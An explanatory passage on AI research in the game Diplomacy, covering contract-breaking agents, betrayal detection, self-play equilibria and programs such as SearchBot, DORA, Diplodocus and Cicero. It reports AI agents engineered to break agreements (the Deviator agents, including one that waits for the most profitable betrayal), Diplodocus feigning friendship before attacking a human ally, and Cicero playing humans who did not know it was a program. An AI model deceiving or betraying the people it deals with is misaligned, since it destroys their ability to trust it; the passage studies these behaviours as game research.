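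The effective ratio also misses much cooperation. If Italy supports an Austrian fleet and this deters Turkey from attacking it, the support has worked, but it counts as ineffective because the fleet would have survived that turn without the support. If two allies each support an attack that needed only one of them, neither support counts. A support meant as an offer of peace doesn't count either. Players also help one another without support orders, by leaving a border empty, convoying an ally's army or attacking a common enemy. In the fight for Burgundy, Italy saves Germany by attacking Marseille, which neither ratio records. Invalid orders are also missing, because Paquette and colleagues' game engine excludes them.

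Hostile acts can even count as cooperation. In the rulebook's Budapest example, Russia tries to ruin Austria's plan by supporting the Austrian army's move from Serbia. This counts as effective cross-power support because the move would have failed without it.

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in messages from human games, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. Players who used any of the eight more often tended to gain more centres that year. Even the strongest correlation, 0.24 for discussing moves, was fairly weak. The causation could also run the other way, since a player who is doing well has more allies to write to and more plans to discuss.

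### Programs that sign contracts and break them

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studied broken promises by building them into the programs. It started with no-press agents trained by Anthony and colleagues and added two simple ways of making agreements, or contracts, about the next turn.

In the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only possible contract is peace. Each agent chooses which of the others to offer it to, and two agents have a contract if each offers it to the other. An agent violates the peace if it tries to enter a province that its partner occupies, enters or stays in a supply centre that its partner owns, or helps another unit do any of this. To decide whether to offer peace, an agent simulates the next turn with and without the contract and compares its estimated chances of winning.

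In the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract lists every order that both partners will give next turn. Each agent can propose one contract to each of the other agents. It then chooses one from those it has proposed or received, and a contract takes effect only if both partners choose it. If an agent proposes a contract that is too selfish, the other agent will probably choose a better offer.

The agents rank these contracts by a rule from game theory, the Nash bargaining solution, which multiplies the two partners' gains over what each could expect without a deal. Suppose two agents each have a 10 percent chance of winning without a contract. A contract that raises their chances to 16 and 11 percent scores 6 × 1 = 6, while one that raises both to 13 percent scores 3 × 3 = 9. The agents rank the second higher, although its total gain is smaller. Since each agent could also make a deal with someone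 else, the program repeatedly updates its estimate of what each would get without this contract.

At first, the researchers made the contracts binding. Negotiating agents won up to 2.49 times as often as silent ones under Propose-Choose and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. Their advantage grew with the number of negotiators in the game.

Kramár and colleagues then introduced agents that could break contracts. A Simple Deviator signs contracts and then chooses its orders as if it had not. A Conditional Deviator assumes its partner will keep the contract and looks for the orders that best exploit this. Even the Simple Deviator did significantly better than agents that always kept their contracts, and the Conditional Deviator won two to three times as often as those agents.

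The researchers tried two defences. A Binary Negotiator refuses all further deals with an agent that has broken a contract. This reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes eliminated it. A Sanctioning Agent goes further and tries to hurt the deviator for the rest of the game. It chooses the orders with the highest value of:

its own chance of winning − α × the deviator's chance of winning.

Kramár and colleagues set α, the weight on the deviator's chance of winning, to 1, so a Sanctioning Agent scores each plan by subtracting the deviator's chance from its own. Suppose one plan would give the agent a 22 percent chance and the deviator 25 percent, while another would give them 20 and 15. The first plan scores −3 and the second scores 5, so the agent chooses the second, giving up 2 percentage points of its own chance to reduce the deviator's by 10. When most of the players were Sanctioning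 Agents, Conditional Deviators won less often than the Sanctioning Agents did.

These deviators broke contracts whenever it seemed even slightly profitable, so they provoked retaliation early. The researchers therefore built a Learned Deviator, which keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the other players' ability to retaliate is low enough. They tuned both thresholds against six Sanctioning Agents, playing more than 40,000 games for each setting.

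The best version kept 99.8 percent of its contracts under Mutual Proposal and 99.7 percent under Propose-Choose. In games where it broke a contract, it first did so on average at turn 82 of 101 and turn 93 of 110, respectively. It won slightly more than half of those games, but it waited until it was already in a strong position, so breaking the contract may not have caused the wins. Overall, it won only 1.7 and 1.0 percent more often than the Sanctioning Agents under the two protocols.

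Kramár and colleagues describe the communication in these games as almost entirely truthful, but they measured how many contracts the agents kept. The Learned Deviator decides whether to break a contract after agreeing to it, so its first breach is closer to a broken promise than to a lie. A Simple Deviator is insincere from the start, yet it keeps some contracts because the orders it prefers happen to be allowed.

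### Do the contracts assume the problem away?

The first experiment assumes that someone enforces agreements, so its 2.49 figure measures the value of a guarantee that Diplomacy players don't have. The later experiments do address the problem of trust without enforcement, since deviators can break any contract, but they make it easier in several ways.

Kramár and colleagues designed the Sanctioning Agents never to break contracts and always to punish agents that do, so the Learned Deviator faces six opponents whose honesty and willingness to retaliate are fixed. The experiment shows that a population committed to punishment can make honesty the better strategy, but does not explain why self-interested players would commit to it. Punishing also hurts the punisher, so each agent would prefer the others to do it. When the researchers examined what would happen if agents could adapt, they found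 that the sanctioning population was close to an equilibrium but not at one. Some agents could gain by breaking contracts or ceasing to punish, so cooperation might erode over time.

A program can also detect every breach with certainty by comparing the published orders with the contract, which covers one turn and specifies which orders are allowed. Human players make vaguer promises, such as "I'll help you in the south", and may have an honest excuse for breaking them. If an agent punished every apparent breach of such promises, it would sometimes attack an honest ally, but accepting excuses would make it easier to exploit.

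### What people write before a betrayal

In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015), Niculae, Kumar and colleagues looked for warning signs of betrayal in 145,000 messages between human players from 249 online games. In one exchange, Austria answers Germany's proposal for a joint plan with "Sounds like a perfect plan! Happy to follow through" and then invades Germany.

The researchers identified friendships and betrayals from the orders. A friendship had to include at least two consecutive, reciprocated acts of support and last at least three seasons. It ended in betrayal if at least two hostile acts followed, and the betrayer was whoever committed the first. This definition doesn't require a lie or a promise. Older friendships were somewhat less likely to end, with a 35 percent chance of ending after two seasons and 23 percent after ten or more.

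"Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal" matched each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length from a similar stage of the game, to separate the effects of language from those of the friendship's age. It used only messages sent before the last friendly act. Eventual betrayers wrote more positively than players in lasting friendships, and they used fewer words about future plans than their victims did. They also became less polite shortly before the betrayal.

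These signs were weak. A statistical model that used them distinguished seasons of doomed friendships from seasons of lasting ones with 57 percent accuracy, compared with 52 percent by chance. A second model, built to identify the season just before the last friendly act, reached an F1 score of 0.31. F1 combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of real cases detected, and a perfect score is 1. Only 14 percent of the seasons were real cases, so a model that gave a warning every season would score about 0.25.

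Niculae and colleagues say their model did better than the victims, who performed at chance level, but this follows from how they chose the cases. Their data include a betrayal only if the victim was still acting as a friend shortly before it, so a player who became suspicious and attacked first or quietly withdrew would not appear as a victim. Some victims may also have had doubts but kept cooperating because they thought the risk was worth taking. The study therefore shows that messages contain faint traces of a coming betrayal, but not that people are unable to notice them.

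Denis Peskov, Benny Cheng and colleagues tested people's judgement more directly in *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020). In 12 games with 17,289 messages, senders marked whether they meant each message to be truthful, and recipients marked whether it seemed truthful. With these labels, researchers can identify a lie even if the sender later keeps the promise, which they could not do from the orders alone.

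Senders reported that fewer than 5 percent of their messages were lies. Recipients missed most of the lies and suspected many honest messages. Their F1 score for detecting lies was about 0.23, which is poor but better than the score below 0.1 they would have got by suspecting every message. A model that used the conversation so far and the balance of power between the two players did about as well as the recipients. More recent work, such as *Should I Trust You?* (2025), uses reinforcement learning to look for deception in the proposals themselves.

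Lies can be rare and still matter. After sending an ally dozens of honest messages, a player may need only one lie, just before an attack, to take several centres. The honest messages help the lie succeed because they give the ally good reason to believe it.

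## Why self-play is not enough with seven players

A player deciding whether to believe a promise, or how to read a support order, needs to know how the other players usually behave. A program can learn this from records of human games. It can instead train only against copies of itself, a method that has produced superhuman programs for chess and Go. Theory explains why a strategy learned this way also works against strangers in those games, but only because they have two players with opposite interests.

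### What two players can guarantee

In the guessing game over two supply centres, an attacker who strikes the richer centre one time in three gains 2/3 on average, whatever the defender does. The defender can also keep the attacker's average gain from exceeding 2/3. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, an average payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can prevent them from exceeding.

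Some games have several equilibria, but with two players it doesn't matter if each has learned a different one. Let u(x, y) be the attacker's average gain when the attacker uses strategy x and the defender uses y. If (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are both equilibria, then:

u(x₁, y₁) ≥ u(x₂, y₁) ≥ u(x₂, y₂) ≥ u(x₁, y₂) ≥ u(x₁, y₁)

The first and third steps hold because an attacker can't increase its gain by leaving an equilibrium, and the second and fourth because a defender can't reduce that gain by leaving one. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all four gains are equal. An attacker who learned x₁ can therefore meet a defender who learned y₂ without either being worse off.

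In a two-player zero-sum game, a program that reaches an equilibrium by playing copies of itself is safe against any opponent. If it plays both sides equally often, it can't lose on average, even to an opponent who knows its strategy.

Not every kind of self-play reaches an equilibrium. The simplest kind, iterated best response, repeatedly trains a program to beat its latest version. In Colonel Blotto, the coin-dividing game, any fixed division among three fields loses to one with an extra coin on two fields and two fewer on the third. Anthony and colleagues found that exact iterated best response made no progress there, because every new strategy was as easy to beat as the last. In fictitious play, each player instead responds to the average of its opponent's play so far. In a two-player zero-sum game, those averages approach an equilibrium. In the guessing game, the attacker's average would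 approach striking the richer centre one time in three.

### The three-player majority game

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used a small game to show what changes when there is a third player. Players A, B and C each secretly choose one of the other two. If two players choose each other, they gain 1/2 each and the third loses 1. Otherwise nobody gains or loses.

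| A chooses | B chooses | C chooses | Payoffs to A, B, C | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | Either | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | Yes |
| C | Either | A | 1/2, −1, 1/2 | Yes |
| Either | C | B | −1, 1/2, 1/2 | Yes |
| B | C | A | 0, 0, 0 | No |
| C | A | B | 0, 0, 0 | No |

Each pairing is an equilibrium. If A and B have chosen each other, C can't break them up, and neither A nor B can get more than 1/2 by switching to C.

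Suppose three groups of programs train separately, and A learns to pair with B in the first group, B with C in the second, and C with A in the third. If A from the first group then plays with B from the second and C from the third, A chooses B, B chooses C and C chooses A, so they all get 0 instead of the 1/2 each earned in its own group. If the same A plays with B and C from the second group, it loses 1. These results occur even though every program plays its part of an equilibrium perfectly, because the parts come from different equilibria.

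No strategy protects A from this, since B and C can always choose each other. Alone, each player can guarantee no more than −1. In a two-player zero-sum game, the amounts the players can guarantee add up to 0, the same total as the payoffs. Here the payoffs also add up to 0, but the guaranteed amounts add up to −3. How the difference is divided depends on who pairs with whom.

Bakhtin and colleagues explain that after two Diplomacy players choose to ally against a third, they must also agree on where to attack, which unit moves and which supports. Each arrangement can be stable once both players expect it, but a support order achieves nothing if the ally doesn't make the supported move.

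### Finding an equilibrium, and what fictitious play still offers

Equilibria are also harder to compute outside two-player zero-sum games. Computers can solve those games in time that grows polynomially with the size of the payoff table. For games in general, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in a class where a solution always exists but no fast general method for finding one is known. The fixed total in Diplomacy doesn't make this easier, because any two-player game, including one where both can gain, becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a third player who has no choices and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two.

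This result concerns the worst case, and Anthony and colleagues could approximate equilibria well enough in small games where each player picked from a short list of trained programs. But even unlimited computing power would not solve the problem of the majority game, because A could know all three pairings and still not know which one B and C expect.

Fictitious play still has a guarantee with many players, but a weaker one. Anthony and colleagues proved that an idealised version, in which players adjust continuously instead of in rounds, leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium. Such an equilibrium assigns a probability to each combination of players' actions so that no player would do better on average by committing in advance to a single action.

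In the majority game, suppose each of the three pairings occurs a third of the time, and the player left out chooses at random. A then averages 0. If A always chose B, it would gain 1/2 when A and B were due to pair and lose 1 when B and C were. When A and C were due to pair, A would average 1/4, because B would choose A half the time. A's overall average would be −1/12, so A has no reason to commit to B.

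The guarantee covers the players' joint behaviour. In this example a pair forms every time because the three choices are coordinated. If each player independently followed its own average behaviour, choosing each of the others half the time, a pair would form in only three quarters of games. A program that plays its part of a coarse correlated equilibrium with strangers therefore has no guarantee of the same result.

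### Self-play makes little difference to DipNet

Paquette and colleagues were the first to try self-play on a neural network that had learned from human Diplomacy games. They had this network, DipNet, play all seven powers for about a million steps. They trained it with a policy-gradient method, which makes orders more likely if they led to better results than expected. Half of the reward came from gaining or losing centres, and half from the final result.

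On TrueSkill, a rating system for games with many players, the original imitation version of DipNet scored 28.1 and the self-play version 27.4, not a significant difference. One self-play agent won 14.0 percent of its games against six imitation agents, while one imitation agent won 6.2 percent against six self-play agents. Self-play therefore made DipNet harder for a lone opponent to beat, but hardly better when it was itself the lone agent. Its support for other powers also became less effective.

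Anthony and colleagues repeated the experiment with their improved network. Its score against the network it started from rose for about three million steps and then declined. Even the best version scored 14.1 percent against six original DipNets, about what an equally strong player would score.

Paquette and colleagues compare the loss of effective support with earlier experiments in which simple policy-gradient methods failed to learn cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. This may partly explain the loss, but their method also had to find good combinations of orders by trial and error. Anthony and colleagues did much better with seven players by changing how the program searched for improvements.

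### Best-response policy iteration

Their method, best-response policy iteration, starts with a policy network and a value network trained on human games. It then repeats three steps:

1. Use Sampled Best Response, the one-turn search, to choose orders for all seven players.
2. Play many games this way.
3. Train the policy network to predict the chosen orders, and the value network to predict the results.

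The versions of the method differ in which opponents the search assumes. Iterated best response (IBR) searches for good moves against the latest version of the program. The other two, FPPI-1 and FPPI-2, approximate fictitious play. FPPI-1 trains its network to reproduce the average of all the responses found so far, including old and possibly weak ones. FPPI-2 searches for good moves against a randomly chosen past version, but trains its network only on the newest responses. It uses the same past version for all six opponents, so their orders fit together as they did in the original games.

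Anthony and colleagues compared the programs in 1v6 matches. The rows show the single agent and the columns its six opponents:

| One copy of | Six DipNets | Six self-play DipNets | Six FPPI-1 | Six IBR | Six FPPI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 14.2% | 8.3% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Self-play DipNet | 15.1% | 14.2% | 2.3% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| FPPI-1 | 26.4% | 28.0% | 14.4% | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| IBR | 20.7% | 30.5% | 20.3% | 12.9% | 10.9% |
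| FPPI-2 | 19.4% | 32.5% | 22.4% | 13.8% | 12.7% |

All three versions clearly beat DipNet. They improved steadily, with nearly every new iteration beating all the earlier ones. IBR avoided the endless cycling that is possible in theory, probably because its search uses random samples and so doesn't always give the same answer.

However, which program does best depends on its opponents. FPPI-2 did best against the other newly trained programs, but FPPI-1 did best against DipNet, the closest to a human player in these tests. During training, scores against the new programs kept rising while scores against DipNet levelled off.

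The source of the candidate orders mattered too. Anthony and colleagues trained versions of FPPI-2 that drew candidates from the original human-imitation network, from the latest trained network, or half from each:

| Source of candidate orders | Score against newly trained programs | Score against six DipNets |
|---|---|---|
| Human imitation only | 9.8% | 24.7% |
| Half from each | 17.6% | 19.4% |
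| Latest network only | 17.4% | 13.2% |

Without human candidates, the program became much stronger against programs like itself but did no better than average against programs that imitate people. Adding them back improved its score against DipNet without lowering its score against the other programs. The two columns of scores don't rise and fall together, so playing strength is not a single quantity.

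The finished programs were also easy to exploit. Anthony and colleagues built exploiters by running the same search against one program, and the strongest won 48 percent of games against six copies of its target. Training made the programs harder to exploit when an opponent had only a few samples of their play, but it barely affected the strongest exploiters.

### SearchBot: an equilibrium for one turn

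Gray and colleagues trained SearchBot without self-play. It combines a network that imitates above-average players on the website webDiplomacy with a new search each turn. The search treats the current turn as a small game in which each of the seven players has a short list of likely actions. It values each outcome as if everyone would play like the imitation network from then on. SearchBot then looks for an equilibrium of this small game and plays its own strategy from it.

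The search uses regret matching, a method that had worked well in poker. For each action, a player keeps a running total of how much better or worse that action would have done than the player's current mix of actions. The player then chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals.

In the guessing game, suppose the attacker starts by choosing evenly and the defender guards the richer centre. Striking the poorer centre would have gained 1 and striking the richer one 0. Subtracting the average gain of 1/2 gives totals of +1/2 for the poorer centre and −1/2 for the richer, so the attacker now always strikes the poorer centre. If the defender guards that one next, the attacker gains nothing but would have gained 2 at the richer centre. The richer centre's total rises to 3/2 while the poorer one's stays at 1/2, so the attacker then strikes the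 richer centre 75 percent of the time and the poorer one 25 percent. Over many rounds, the average strategy approaches the equilibrium.

Seven players with 25 actions each have about six billion joint actions. Regret matching samples one action per player in each round and compares it with that player's alternatives, so each round needs only 7 × 25 = 175 comparisons. SearchBot ran 256 to 4,096 rounds and typically took 2 to 20 minutes per turn.

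Gray and colleagues entered SearchBot anonymously in 116 no-press games on webDiplomacy. It averaged 26.6 percent of the points, with a standard error of 3.2, and ranked 17th of 901 players. They also invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to look for weaknesses in games of one human against six copies of the same program. Over 35 games with each program, the two experts averaged 39.1 percent against DipNet, 22.5 percent against SearchBot's imitation network and 5.7 percent against SearchBot.

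A trained opponent did better than the experts. SearchBot was too slow to train against, so the researchers trained a faster network to copy it. The opponent scored at least 42 percent against six copies of this network, though SearchBot itself is probably harder to exploit.

SearchBot worked even though regret matching guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium with seven players. Separate copies of SearchBot could have computed incompatible equilibria, but Gray and colleagues combined the results of independent searches and found the combined results about as close to equilibrium as the originals. The human data probably helped, because every search took its candidate actions and expected future play from the same network trained to imitate humans.

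Preparing only for those habits was less reliable. A program called BRBot, which chose the best reply to the imitation network instead of looking for an equilibrium, scored 69.3 percent against six copies of that network, compared with 52.7 percent for SearchBot. But one BRBot scored only 11.1 percent against six SearchBots, while one SearchBot scored 17.2 percent against six BRBots.

### DORA: the same method with two players and with seven

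Bakhtin and colleagues removed the human data altogether in 2021. Their program, DORA, started with random networks. At each position, it sampled candidate actions and used regret matching to find an approximate equilibrium for that turn. It then trained one network to predict the equilibrium's value and another to propose the actions the equilibrium used. It also found new candidates by making small local changes to good actions, as described earlier.

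DORA first played a popular two-player variant in which France and Austria compete on the full map under the usual rules. Leading players of the variant could practise against it as much as they liked before playing 26 counted games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73 percent as France, although France wins only about a third of games between equal programs. After a statistical correction for luck, its overall score was 78 percent.

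DORA was still far from an exact equilibrium. A program that Bakhtin and colleagues trained specifically to beat DORA won 90.5 percent of its games against it. The guarantee of safety applies only to an exact equilibrium, but a program can beat the best human players while still far from one.

With seven players, the same method gave a very different result. Bakhtin and colleagues compared DORA with SearchBot and with a program that started from networks trained on human games and then improved through self-play:

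| One copy of | Six SearchBots | Six DORAs | Six self-play programs with a human start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Self-play with a human start | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

One DORA playing against six SearchBots scored slightly below the 14.3 percent expected if all seven players were equally strong. One SearchBot playing against six DORAs did far worse. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA a second time with different random numbers. One copy from the first run scored 7.5 percent against six from the second, and one from the second scored 3.2 percent against six from the first.

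These low scores in both directions are hard to explain by strength alone. If one program were better, it should have scored more than one seventh when it played alone. The results make sense if each run had settled on its own way of choosing allies and matching orders, so that any newcomer's choices didn't fit with those of the other players, as in the majority game.

DORA's results suggest that seven-player Diplomacy is hard mainly because a player needs other players whose habits it hasn't learned, rather than because it has so many possible orders. The two-player and seven-player games have the same map, the same kinds of order and simultaneous moves, so both give a player an enormous choice of orders. If that choice had been the main obstacle, DORA should have failed against people in the two-player game too, but it failed to stand out only in the seven-player game.

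The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because seven-player DORA may also have been less well trained. A seven-player game has more varied positions, and the program has to judge every player's prospects. But weaker training wouldn't explain why SearchBot did so badly among six DORAs.

Starting from human play also made a large difference. That program did best when the researchers froze the network that proposed actions during training games and stopped training early. Further self-play moved it away from strategies that worked with humanlike players.

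### Rewarding a program for staying close to people

Freezing a network is a crude way to preserve human habits. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a more adjustable method called piKL. A player looks for the policy π with the highest value of:

expected payoff − λ × D(π, τ)

Here τ is a policy that imitates people, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π departs from it:

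D(π, τ) = the sum over all actions a of π(a) × log(π(a)/τ(a))

The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows quickly if π often chooses actions that people almost never choose. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from human play. If Q(a) is the expected payoff of action a, the best policy has π(a) proportional to τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people choose a cautious action 90 percent of the time and a bold one 10 percent, but the bold one is worth 0.30 and the cautious one only 0.20:

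| λ | Probability of the bold action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% |
| 0.1 | 23.2% |
| 0.01 | 99.96% |

The program plays almost exactly like a person when λ is large and mostly takes the better action when λ is small. But even a small λ has an effect. If people chose the bold action only once in a million, a program with λ = 0.01 would choose it about 2 percent of the time.

The human policy can also determine which equilibrium a program plays. Suppose that in records of the majority game, B chooses A 80 percent of the time and C chooses either player equally often. A then averages 0.30 by choosing B and 0.15 by choosing C. A program that plays A and starts from these records therefore has a reason to pair with B, whereas one that starts from nothing may learn any of the three pairings.

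*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this idea to train the program Diplodocus. The training kept most of DORA's procedure but replaced regret matching with a form of piKL. It also replaced the single λ with a range, to represent players who stick to human habits to different degrees. When choosing its own orders, Diplodocus usually takes λ = 0.0001, while allowing for opponents with values up to 0.1. It therefore expects fairly human play from others but is almost free to choose the reply it expects to score best.

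On the first turn it uses larger values, which make its openings more varied and humanlike. The human policy τ stays the same throughout training, so the standard for humanlike play can't drift. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), which applies the method to the cooperative card game Hanabi, keeps its human policy fixed for the same reason. Cicero, the program that negotiates in English, also plans with a version of piKL.

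The theory is still much stronger for two players. Bakhtin and colleagues proved that in two-player zero-sum games, their method converges to a single equilibrium of the modified game. For seven players, they proved only that a player's average regret, with the penalty included, shrinks towards zero. This doesn't establish whether the method chooses allies well in Diplomacy, so that has to be tested in experiments.

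### Diplodocus against people

In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues organised a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program. The players were anonymous and knew that a program was present, but not which power it controlled. The researchers paid people by the hour instead of by results, to discourage collusion. Turns lasted five minutes. From 1909 each game had a 20 percent chance of ending every year, rising to 40 percent in 1913, so nobody could plan around a known last turn. (By mistake, the contractor running the tournament ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.)

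Four programs played 50 games each. They were two versions of Diplodocus, called High and Low after the values of λ used in their training, DORA, and a new BRBot trained to beat an imitation of human play:

| Program | Average score | Standard error | Elo rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 | 32 |

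The ranking covers the programs and people who played at least five games. Both versions of Diplodocus averaged more than everyone else who played more than two games. The person ranked second averaged 25 percent over 13 games, and another person averaged 22 percent over 57 games.

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that fifty games are too few to show that Diplodocus was better than the best human players, or even better than BRBot. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times its standard error, so it is much less likely to be luck. DORA, which was trained by self-play alone, did about as well as an average participant.

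Three expert players also reviewed games from each program without knowing which was which. All three picked a Diplodocus as the strongest, but one called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak". They agreed more about DORA, which they criticised for attacking too many neighbours and misjudging how people would react. One noticed that DORA, playing France, attacked its only ally, Italy. According to another comment, BRBot signalled friendship to every power at once, which gave them no information.

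### Unfamiliar strategies that depend on familiar opponents

Diplodocus was trained to stay close to human play, but it still played unconventionally. In *AI Finds A Way*, Zijlstra, who was involved in Cicero's development, describes how Diplodocus played Germany. People usually build armies for Germany, which has a long land border. Diplodocus built mainly fleets and attacked Scandinavia, leaving its western front weak. France could have exploited this weakness, but most people playing France didn't, because they saw no threat in a Germany full of fleets.

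In another game, Diplodocus played England and gave up its entire homeland, so it could no longer build units. It pushed into areas that were easier to defend, later recaptured its home centres and finished in a very strong position.

Zijlstra also says that after Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into his Austrian home centre, it built two fleets and repeatedly supported his units when they didn't need it. He read these signals as a human player would, as an offer to work together, so he accepted and left himself slightly exposed. Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

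These are one player's recollections of memorable games, so they don't show how often such plans succeeded. But they fit the way Diplodocus was trained, because it learned its value estimates against opponents modelled on people, and leaving the western front open works if French players usually hold back. The opening might stop working if French players learned to attack a Germany that builds fleets. An equilibrium strategy in a two-player game wouldn't depend on how the opponent usually plays.

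Zijlstra has adopted some of these ideas. When attacked in no-press games, he now heads for Scandinavia or Iberia instead of defending his home centres first. He suspects the full German opening would raise his average score, but he still avoids it because it commits him to an ally before he knows whether that player is friendly.

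## Negotiating in ordinary language: Cicero and general language models

In a full-press game, Zijlstra could ask France about its intentions before building a German navy. France might promise peace, suggest a joint attack on England, or lie. Diplomat and the DAIDE programs could negotiate too, but only in formal languages with a limited set of statements. A program that plays ordinary full-press games has to understand whatever people write and reply with messages they will act on.

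### What a useful message requires

Suppose it is Spring 1901 and Italy writes to Austria: "I'll support your fleet in Trieste from Venice, so your army in Budapest is free to take Serbia." The message matches the board, since Italy has an army in Venice, Venice borders Trieste, and Budapest borders Serbia. A language model could just as fluently offer to support a fleet that is no longer on the board.

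The message also has to fit Italy's own plan. If the army in Venice is going to Piedmont, Austria will rely on support that never comes, and Italy may lose an ally by accident. The offer has to appeal to Austria, which gains a supply centre here but would ignore an equally clear request to hand over Trieste. Italy must also remember what it wrote, because Austria may mention the offer three turns later, and Italy may have told Turkey something different.

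Formal languages remove some of this work, because software can reject any proposal that the rules don't allow. Programs that traded in the board game Settlers of Catan, for example, used a small, fixed set of signals. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Meta's paper on Cicero, says that success in Diplomacy depends much more than in Catan on how persuasive and informative a player's messages are.

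### How Cicero turns a plan into a message

Cicero's language network has 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and first learned from internet text. Meta's researchers then trained it on about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on webDiplomacy. A network that only imitated these conversations would write the kind of thing Diplomacy players write, whether or not it suited the position. Cicero therefore decides what to do before it decides what to say:

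1. **Predict.** One network reads the board and Cicero's conversations and estimates which orders each player is likely to give.
2. **Plan.** A search using piKL, the method that penalises departures from human play, revises these predictions and chooses Cicero's own orders.
3. **Choose an intent.** The intent is a set of orders for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. Cicero's part comes from its plan, and the other part consists of orders that would help Cicero and that the recipient might plausibly accept.
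4. **Write.** The language network receives the intent, the position and the conversation, and produces candidate messages.
5. **Filter.** Other programs discard messages that seem nonsensical, contradict the intent or would harm Cicero's position.

Cicero repeats the process as messages arrive, so a reply can change its plan.

The planning step keeps Cicero from relying too heavily on other players' messages. In human games, a player who writes "I won't attack you" often means it, so a network that only imitated people might leave its border undefended against anyone who wrote that sentence. The planning step also takes into account what the sender would gain by attacking.

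Training the network to follow intents was difficult because game records contain messages and orders but not the players' intentions. For each message, the researchers estimated which orders the sender and recipient would most likely have given if no more messages had been sent. They labeled the message with those orders as its intent, and the network learned which messages go with which plans. During a game, the planner supplies the intent instead.

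In the Italian example, the intent would be for Venice to support Trieste and for Budapest to move to Serbia. One filter checks whether a message makes those orders more believable to Austria, which would rule out a friendly note about moving to Piedmont. Another estimates how Austria would respond and rejects the message if the likely response is bad for Italy. If Italy were planning to attack Trieste, this filter should stop it from telling Austria.

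Experts rated unfiltered messages from three versions of the network in 126 situations:

| What the network received | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Particularly good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Board information mainly prevented mistakes about the position, while intents mainly kept messages consistent with the plan. Even the full version's messages contradicted the position about one time in eight, so Cicero needed filters.

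The researchers also tried to make Cicero imitate good players. They labelled each training message with its sender's rating on a scale of one to five, then always gave the network a five during play. Its first messages were still uneven because it had no earlier conversation to continue, so the researchers inserted sample messages by Diplomacy experts into the conversation history. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs, people preferred the messages written with these samples 73 percent of the time. Imitation also led Cicero to overuse "he" for other players, since 75 percent of the pronouns counted in the training messages were masculine and 1 percent were feminine.

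Cicero had a short memory because its language network could read at most 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, including the position, past orders and conversations with all six opponents. When planning, Cicero considered how a message would affect the current turn's orders, but not how it would affect a relationship over the rest of the game. A human player might give up a centre this year to be trusted five years later, but Cicero had no direct way to work out whether that was worthwhile.

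### Forty games against people

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy against 82 people. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, compared with 15 in the standard board game. Games stopped at the end of 1908 if nobody had won, and the researchers used sum-of-squares scoring.

Cicero averaged 25.8 percent of the points. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants within the league.

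Cicero averaged 25.8 percent, 1.8 times the 14.3 percent that seven equal players would average. This is a strong result against people who could talk to one another and combine against the leader. Reports often add that Cicero scored more than twice its opponents' average of 12.4 percent. That comparison is less fair and isn't additional evidence, because the other six players had to share the remaining 74.2 percent.

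Players couldn't see one another's usernames and didn't know that a program was in their game, although the website told users that it took part in AI research. The researchers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human. They also expected people to treat a known program differently. In earlier no-press experiments, some players had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. The researchers told the participants about Cicero afterwards and asked permission to publish their conversations.

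This secrecy made the test fairer in one way, but it also means the score only measures how well Cicero negotiated with people who thought it was human. If they had known it was an AI, some might have refused to ally with it, while others might have trusted it more.

The time limit also matters, because a player writing to all six rivals in five minutes has 50 seconds for each, which leaves little time for long arguments or for checking one player's story with another. It is unclear whether this helped Cicero, since short exchanges suited its limited memory but left it less time to plan. Ending games in 1908 removed the late stages, when alliances are under most strain because someone is close to 18 centres.

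### Did Cicero win by negotiating?

Cicero could have scored well through good tactics, good negotiation or both. Diplodocus, from the same group and with a similar planning method, averaged 26 to 27 percent in its no-press tournament without sending any messages. The two events had different players and conditions, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the Diplodocus result shows that a program can use orders alone to get about as large a share as Cicero did.

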